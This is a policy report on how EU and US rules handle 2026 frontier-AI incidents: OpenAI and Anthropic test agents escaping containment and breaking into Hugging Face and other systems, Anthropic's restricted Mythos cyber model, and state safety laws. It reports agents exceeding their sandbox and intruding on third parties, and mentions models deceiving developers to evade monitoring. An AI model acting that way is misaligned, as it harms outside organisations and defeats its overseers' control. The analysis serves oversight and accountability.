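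OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Companies often have a legal reason to wait, since an early statement may turn out to be wrong or look like a confession. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting providers of high-risk systems send an incomplete first report and complete it later. In November 2025 the Commission also published a reporting template for models with systemic risk and clarified that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

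### The exemption for research and testing

Even a serious incident may fall outside the AI Act if it happens during research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

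The first exemption is the weaker defence for an AI company, because a developer testing a model it hopes to sell can hardly say that science is its sole purpose. OpenAI could make the argument more easily for the unreleased model to which it mainly attributed the Hugging Face break-in, and which it described as an internal research model, although commercial research usually serves a company's products eventually.

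These exemptions protect academics less than one might expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their models and code on platforms such as Hugging Face may be liable under the Act. On a broad reading of the second exemption, a university group could have duties for uploading a modest model even though a company privately testing a far more dangerous one would have none.

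Most of the dispute concerns the exemption in Article 2(8). In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the Centre for European Policy, reads it broadly. He argues that it covers this case because the model was unreleased and the test was internal, and that the duty to report doesn't apply because it falls only on providers of models already on the market. He concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the case to the AI Office. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers quoted in October took a similar view.

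The opposing argument starts with the exception for real-world testing, because the agents ended up in real systems. But MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exception applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data and check that a system complies. That describes a planned trial, such as a new driving system on a public road, whereas OpenAI had planned a contained test.

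A Commission official gave Euronews a simpler rule in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Punto Informatico quotes in Italian. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

The official's rule works reasonably well for reporting, because a company reports an incident only after it has happened, but less well for prevention. If the Act does not apply until a model gets out of its test environment, the company has no duty under the Act to make that environment secure until it has already failed. The rule also has no obvious basis in the wording of Article 2(8), which depends on whether the model is on the market, not on its effects. A court might still accept the rule, on the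 view that an exemption for testing should not cover what a model does outside the test.

### Why the next case might not be reportable

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that a company might not have to report a future incident. Herbosch is a member of the Commission's Scientific Panel.

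The two models OpenAI was testing show how both halves of that conclusion could be true. GPT-5.6 Sol was a released model, and the other was unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when the test ran, the test did not come "before" its release, and OpenAI had Article 55 duties as its provider. The other model's part in the break-in would not cancel those duties. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model and Hugging Face had suffered the same break-in, OpenAI could have said that no model on the market was involved.

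By the same reasoning, Anthropic might have to report one break-in but not another from the same series of tests, depending on which model was running and whether it was already on sale. According to the unsigned report, Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that are never released to the public. Recital 97 gives this view some support. Under it, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into someone else's computer might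 fail the second.

There is good reason to exempt testing, since developers should look for dangerous abilities before release and may look less hard if every experiment brings paperwork and the risk of a fine. Arnold and Llerena accept that badly designed reporting rules can discourage careful assessment, and suggest that a company could send a simple notice first and a fuller account once it has dealt with the incident. A duty to report only when a model enters someone else's system would add almost no work to ordinary research, since a contained test would produce nothing to report.

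Küsters points out that the gap is built into the law, because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen before release. He wants the Commission to explain how companies should report incidents from such tests, either in the Code of Practice or in guidance on Article 55. Either would be quicker than amending the Act, which some lawmakers are discussing, but guidance cannot override an exemption in the law. If the broad reading of Article 2(8) is right, only an amendment would make reporting compulsory.

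### The Commission's inquiries

By early August the Commission was in talks with both companies, as The Next Web reported. OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name the providers. The meeting also covered whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and the prospect of AI systems that improve their successors. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

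*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission said it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission still needed the companies to tell it how many other cases there were.

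A formal request is harder to ignore than the earlier talks. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing a request or giving misleading answers. The Commission can therefore punish a misleading account of an incident even if it never proves that the incident broke the Act.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

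Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would avoid part of the dispute about testing. Since the duty to assess risks also covers development, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic should have foreseen that an agent built to hack might leave its test environment, and did too little about it. It would not have to show that the break-in was a serious incident. OpenAI's late-May warning would be useful evidence. But the Commission would also have to show that Article 2(8) does not rule out this approach, and legal experts have questioned whether it can.

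The duties in Article 55 already applied when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did before then. A late report, or weak security that continued into the autumn, would be easier to punish.

### If the companies had said nothing

Without the companies' own statements, the public would probably know about only two of the five cases in the table. Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI made its statement, and outside researchers had traced the posts on the wiki to OpenAI's agents. In the Hugging Face case, people would know that an AI agent was responsible but perhaps not whose it was, and they would not know that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs seven weeks earlier.

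The other three cases became known because a company investigated and then told someone. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, so it might not have found its own incidents if OpenAI had said nothing. Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

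The companies also decided how much their disclosures revealed. After OpenAI's July statement, Arnold and Llerena listed what it had left out, including how hard the test environment had been to escape and whether there had been earlier incidents. OpenAI answered some of this in its August report and allowed an outside investigation, though it could have refused. The research group GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the EU rules require no independent investigation, and that the limited, voluntary investigations so far have left important questions unanswered. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

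Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information also invites more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents and may now face formal investigations. A developer that never searched its test records would have nothing to disclose and would, for now, face less risk of investigation.

The Commission could reduce that advantage without a new law by having its AI Office ask every provider of a model with systemic risk whether it has searched all its records, and what it found. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, which is hard to do without looking for them. Anthropic's search reportedly covered 141,006 test runs and found six with problems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that checked a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of finding any.

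## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides who may use a dangerous capability

Anthropic never meant its models to break into other organisations' systems during tests. In April 2026, however, it deliberately kept a new model with the same kind of ability off general sale and chose for itself who could use it. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find serious software flaws and work out how to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people.

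### The launch of Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

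Anthropic gave two main reasons for restricting access. First, the capability helps attackers as much as defenders, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses. Second, it expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps without its caution, and it wanted the owners of important software to start repairing their code before then.

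No law required Anthropic to withhold the model or to share it with anyone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and withholding a model is one way to do that, but in April the European Commission could not yet enforce this requirement. The Act also doesn't specify who should get a dangerous model first.

Some experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's evidence includes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This supports the claim that the model was a real advance, but not every claim about how far ahead of its rivals it was.

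### Bankers and finance officials hear the news

On the day of the launch, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI (2)* (2026). The public learned of the Treasury meeting two days later from unnamed sources. White House adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

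No rule required the meeting or told the banks what to do afterwards. Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand, also by choice.

The following week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss government debt and the conflict in the Middle East, but Mythos dominated their conversations, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic as a responsible company but said, "I don't think there is a governance framework" for such models.

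Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, and he asked Anthropic to brief its members. On 18 May, Palyekar and Parashuraman reported for Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic was set to do so. The board's spokesperson said that it "welcomes engagement with Anthropic and other firms" but did not confirm a briefing. Bailey could only ask because the board coordinates national regulators and has no power to summon a company.

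### European banks without access

JPMorganChase was the only bank in the programme at launch, though within ten days the heads of several other American banks said they were testing the model too. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank warned lenders that they now needed to fix even minor flaws urgently, because a system like Mythos could combine them into a serious attack. According to Start Magazine, the central bank acknowledged that euro area banks could not use the model to look for those flaws.

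European law did not help the banks get Claude Mythos Preview. The Digital Operational Resilience Act makes large financial firms test their defences with simulated attacks, but ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that it does not guarantee them the tools to do so. Even if the EU's financial authorities had designated Anthropic as a critical supplier, they could not have ordered it to supply a bank.

Euro area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models", according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Michael Theurer, who oversees banking supervision at Germany's Bundesbank, told Becker of Reuters that European governments should make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States".

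Theurer had good reason to mention the United States. In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It was concerned about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. At the same time, the administration wanted wider access for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access (1)* (2026). The objection had no legal force, but Anthropic had reason to heed it if it hoped to sell to the government.

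Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on the model's abilities, according to Banking Exchange. But it declined an invitation to discuss them with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to OpenAI's latest model, IAPP reported.

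### The offer to ENISA and the American order

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. No law required this offer either. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

While they negotiated, the US government intervened. By June Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5, and had released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the general public. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer.

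This was the first legally compelled step in the affair, and it reduced access. The letter did not explain the government's concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

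The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a group of American organisations with separate government approval had already regained access to Mythos 5.

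ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the offer and five months after the launch of Project Glasswing. It did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model, did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

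### The Commission's action plan

On 7 July, three months after the launch, the Commission presented a plan for dealing with such models. The Commission and ENISA will write a "blueprint" for how European organisations can get access to advanced AI for cybersecurity (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ENISA and the Commission's research centre will build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments, which Techzine expects by the end of 2026. A new EU capacity for evaluating models should be ready in 2027. In the meantime, the plan encourages organisations to use the models they can already get, including open-source ones, to look for flaws.

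The blueprint may speed up negotiations, since ENISA and Anthropic spent months settling terms that a standard agreement could have covered. But it will only be guidance, so a developer can still refuse.

The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act cover only its own checks on models and their providers. The Act doesn't give the Commission a way to get access to a model for a bank that wants to search its own software for flaws.

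### Who chose, and by what rules

Anthropic chose the recipients. At the launch, it described them only as organisations responsible for critical software. It gave more detail on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Neither announcement mentions a way to appeal a refusal or a duty to explain one.

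The test is sensible because, if Anthropic could safely admit only 200 organisations, it would protect the most people by choosing those that make the most widely used software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, and everyone who installs the update benefits, including employees of banks that Anthropic left out. A wider release would have helped more defenders, but one careless or dishonest recipient could have let attackers use the model.

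But this protection covers only shared software. A large bank also runs programs its own staff wrote, some of them decades old, and connects them in ways no other company does. Updates from Microsoft or Mozilla don't fix those programs. JPMorganChase could examine its own code with Mythos in April, while a bank in Frankfurt or Madrid could not. If an attacker obtained a similar model that summer, the European bank would be the easier target, and its customers would bear part of the loss even though they had no say in who was given access.

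The choice also affected competition. As launch partners, the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use a tool that their smaller rivals could not get. Anthropic also chose Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell its models through their clouds. A list based only on how widely their software is used would include them too, so their selection doesn't show that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Anthropic has not published the applications it refused or how it ranked applications.

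Private control also makes everyone else dependent on one company's goodwill. Anthropic could have charged more, admitted only its best customers, or told nobody about the model. Officials were fortunate that it chose to warn them. Its good conduct in April did not commit it to acting the same way later, and its policy could change if it got new owners or ran short of money.

Giving the decision to a government does not solve the problem by itself. The June order came without detailed reasons and cut off customers around the world on the evening it arrived. Anthropic objected that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The objection is reasonable, but it applies just as well to Anthropic's own control of Mythos, because a European bank that asked for access in April had no such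 process either.

Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, bringing together companies and public authorities, might eventually be best placed to do this work. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and include representatives of the organisations left out. It would still need the developer's consent, or a law, to decide who uses the model.

### A proposal for recorded meetings

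*A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a proposal in the Yale Journal on Regulation by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, deals with how public authorities pass on such warnings. It examines the Treasury meeting of 7 April. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, but the head of JPMorganChase could not. Those who attended left without a written record of what officials had told them or what they had to do about it.

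Shah argues that the warning could have legal consequences anyway. Suppose hackers later break into one of these banks through the kind of flaw Mythos finds. Shareholders could sue the directors for ignoring a red flag. Investors could claim that the bank had not disclosed a serious risk its chief executive knew about. The Federal Trade Commission, or a plaintiff using its standard, could argue that the bank's security was unreasonable given the warning. In each case, the court would have to reconstruct the meeting from people's memories.

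He wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the other federal bank regulators and the US cybersecurity agency to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- the conditions that justify a meeting, such as a credible assessment that a model is far better at finding or exploiting flaws than earlier tools;
- who must attend, including the largest banks and major energy and healthcare organisations;
- a written summary from the officials, delivered by a set deadline;
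- a duty for each organisation to send the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and update its assessment of cyber risk.

Officials may prefer to leave no written record, because lawyers can demand it in court and it limits what officials can say next time. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of what the warning required, and officials can't see or correct those versions.

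The last part of the proposal would have the most effect, since a bank could no longer ignore a warning without leaving evidence. But the summary would stay confidential, so a regional bank running the same software as Citigroup would learn nothing from it. The guidance would also apply only after a developer had chosen to tell the government about its model, and it would not affect who gets to use the model.

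### How long the head start lasted

Restricting a model gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can get a similar one. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

OpenAI moved faster than that, and within ten days of the launch it was sharing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, with vetted organisations. In May it offered European banks GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* describes as a close replacement for Mythos. By September, ENISA was testing OpenAI's more advanced GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The head start therefore lasted between a few weeks and five months, depending on how closely a model must match Mythos to count as a rival.

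The competition weakened Anthropic's control over who could defend themselves and gave European banks another supplier to ask. It also meant Anthropic could no longer keep the capability scarce by being cautious. The public's safety then depended on the safeguards and customer checks of every company with such a model.

Anthropic widened access in stages. The programme grew from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and Anthropic then released a restricted version to the public as Fable 5. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. By 12 June, it had released Fable 5 and was describing the model's safeguards as substantially more effective than any earlier ones. The company had tested them for weeks with outside help, but outsiders had little chance to examine such a large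 change of position.

Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's best models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic vets applicants. An application process is fairer than an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who gets access. The company has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools.

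### Thousands of flaws waiting for repair

The head start was also useful only if people repaired the flaws. In its update of 22 May, again titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Most of these were in the partners' private code, so outsiders cannot count how many the partners fixed. Repairs to open-source software are easier to track because Anthropic reports flaws to the people who maintain each project and publishes running totals.

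| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Fixed** | 97 | 629 |
| **Reported but not fixed** | 1,499 | 4,458 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures for reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. Between the two, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent no new reports.

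That estimate is probably too high, because some reports will never lead to a fix. Outside security firms reviewed only 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

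The model also overstates how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the two most serious categories, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a later Anthropic scanning service and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess (Garrity, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, VulnCheck, 2026). Even a mistaken report takes time to check, and many maintainers are volunteers.

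VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them between early September and November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck uses the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The larger total stood at 421 in Garrity's September article, so by that measure maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in the same two months. Even at that rate, they fixed flaws far more slowly than new ones were reported.

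VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, or defenders may have repaired the flaws in time. The finding is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

Organisations with paid staff coped better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. Businesses using another of Anthropic's models on their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview at the launch, and $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. But by May some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and it had concluded that finding flaws was no longer the hard part and that there were too few people to check and repair them.

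Attackers could find a flaw while it waits for repair. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in September and 1,670 in November, which suggests that other people are increasingly finding the same flaws. Anthropic's policy has been to publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available. From January 2027 it plans to give maintainers 30 days for the most serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair, so many projects could meet the new deadline. A volunteer with twenty reports waiting might miss it, and attackers could then read the details before a repair exists.

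## American state laws and the White House Accord: published plans and outside auditors

When Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview in April 2026, California was the only American state with a law in force on the most capable AI models. That law, SB 53, requires developers to publish their plans for preventing a disaster but does not require them to get permission to release a model. New York had passed a similar law that was not yet in force, and Illinois followed in July. The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements, including one that six companies signed at the White House in September.

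### Which models and which dangers the laws cover

The three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies.

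New York's law, the RAISE Act, originally covered models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then aligned it with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the revenue test now decides which developers count as large. The test spares small companies, but a developer's revenue doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in sales could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a safety plan.

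SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
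- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

This is much narrower than systemic risk in either of the EU's digital laws. The sexualised images that Grok posted on X would not qualify, however many people they harmed, and neither would a hiring model that rejects the same applicants everywhere. The words "single incident" also exclude damage that builds up slowly.

### What developers must publish and report

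California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they will do if they find them and how they protect their models from theft. Many developers already published such plans voluntarily, but until 2026 they could ignore them without breaking any law on AI safety. The state does not decide how much risk is acceptable, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

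*SB 53* also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must include a summary of its risk assessment in that report, and must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to that office, or reports of safety incidents, under the state's public records law.

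| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Deadline to report a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
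| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | From January 2028 |

In California, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the department and share the cost of supervision, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A report must state whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally, IRMI notes.

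The short deadlines would not necessarily have produced reports on the break-ins of 2026. Under California's definition, the loss of control or theft of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI would have had a strong argument that it did not have to report the incident to California.

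Employees may be the first to notice that a company is not following its own framework. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to let them raise concerns internally and anonymously. MultiState reports that the final version of New York's law dropped both whistleblower protection and outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels in the Illinois law similar to California's.

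The fines are very small for the largest companies. OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune, so it took in $3 million, the largest fine for a single violation, about every half hour. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI, or 500 times as much. If skipping a required step raised OpenAI's revenue by 1 percent for three days, the extra revenue would be about $4 million, more than the fine. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company would also dislike the publicity. New York's lawmakers originally set the limits ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, but those fines would also have been small for OpenAI.

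### Most Claude models of 2026 used less compute

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

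California counts the computing operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. New York adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState, and Illinois closely follows both. Kaplan may not have counted operations exactly as these laws do, but if his figures are close, the laws do not cover most of the year's Claude models.

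Anthropic itself is a frontier developer, because a company becomes one once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" implies that some Claude models passed it. The company must keep a framework and protect whistleblowers, and from 2028 Illinois will require it to have an auditor. But the duty to publish a report on release applies separately to each frontier model, and critical safety incidents are also defined by what a frontier model does.

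Suppose a developer trains one model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and six months later better methods let it train a more capable one with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer has to publish a report on the first model but not on the second. If the second model escaped and injured someone, the developer might not have to report the incident either. The framework would not help with the second model if it covered only the models the law requires it to cover.

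Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but these laws would not stop it from publishing less about models below the threshold. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models the laws cover, because California does not require developers to disclose their training compute.

Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations would bring many of these models back under the law, but it would also cover more models that are no longer advanced. A simpler fix would be to apply the reporting duties to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases or uses internally, unless the developer can show that it is no more capable than models already available. The number of operations would then matter only for identifying which companies the law covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting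 by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California considered mandatory audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models in 2024, but later chose a law based on transparency (Silberman and Craig, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source developers.

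NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. They would catch a company that promised to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped a test, but not one that ran every test with a reckless passing mark. Audits of online platforms have a similar weakness.

Still, a company that expects an audit has to keep records of its tests, and those records could later help a regulator or a court. The audit also makes it harder for the company to leave vague promises in its framework, because an auditor cannot easily check them.

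### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board.

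The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

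A company that misses the deadlines faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The government could still respond by favouring other companies when it buys AI, or by using powers unrelated to the Accord, such as those it used in June to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims, so a company would take a legal risk if it falsely announced that it had met a commitment, though it would break no law by openly abandoning the Accord.

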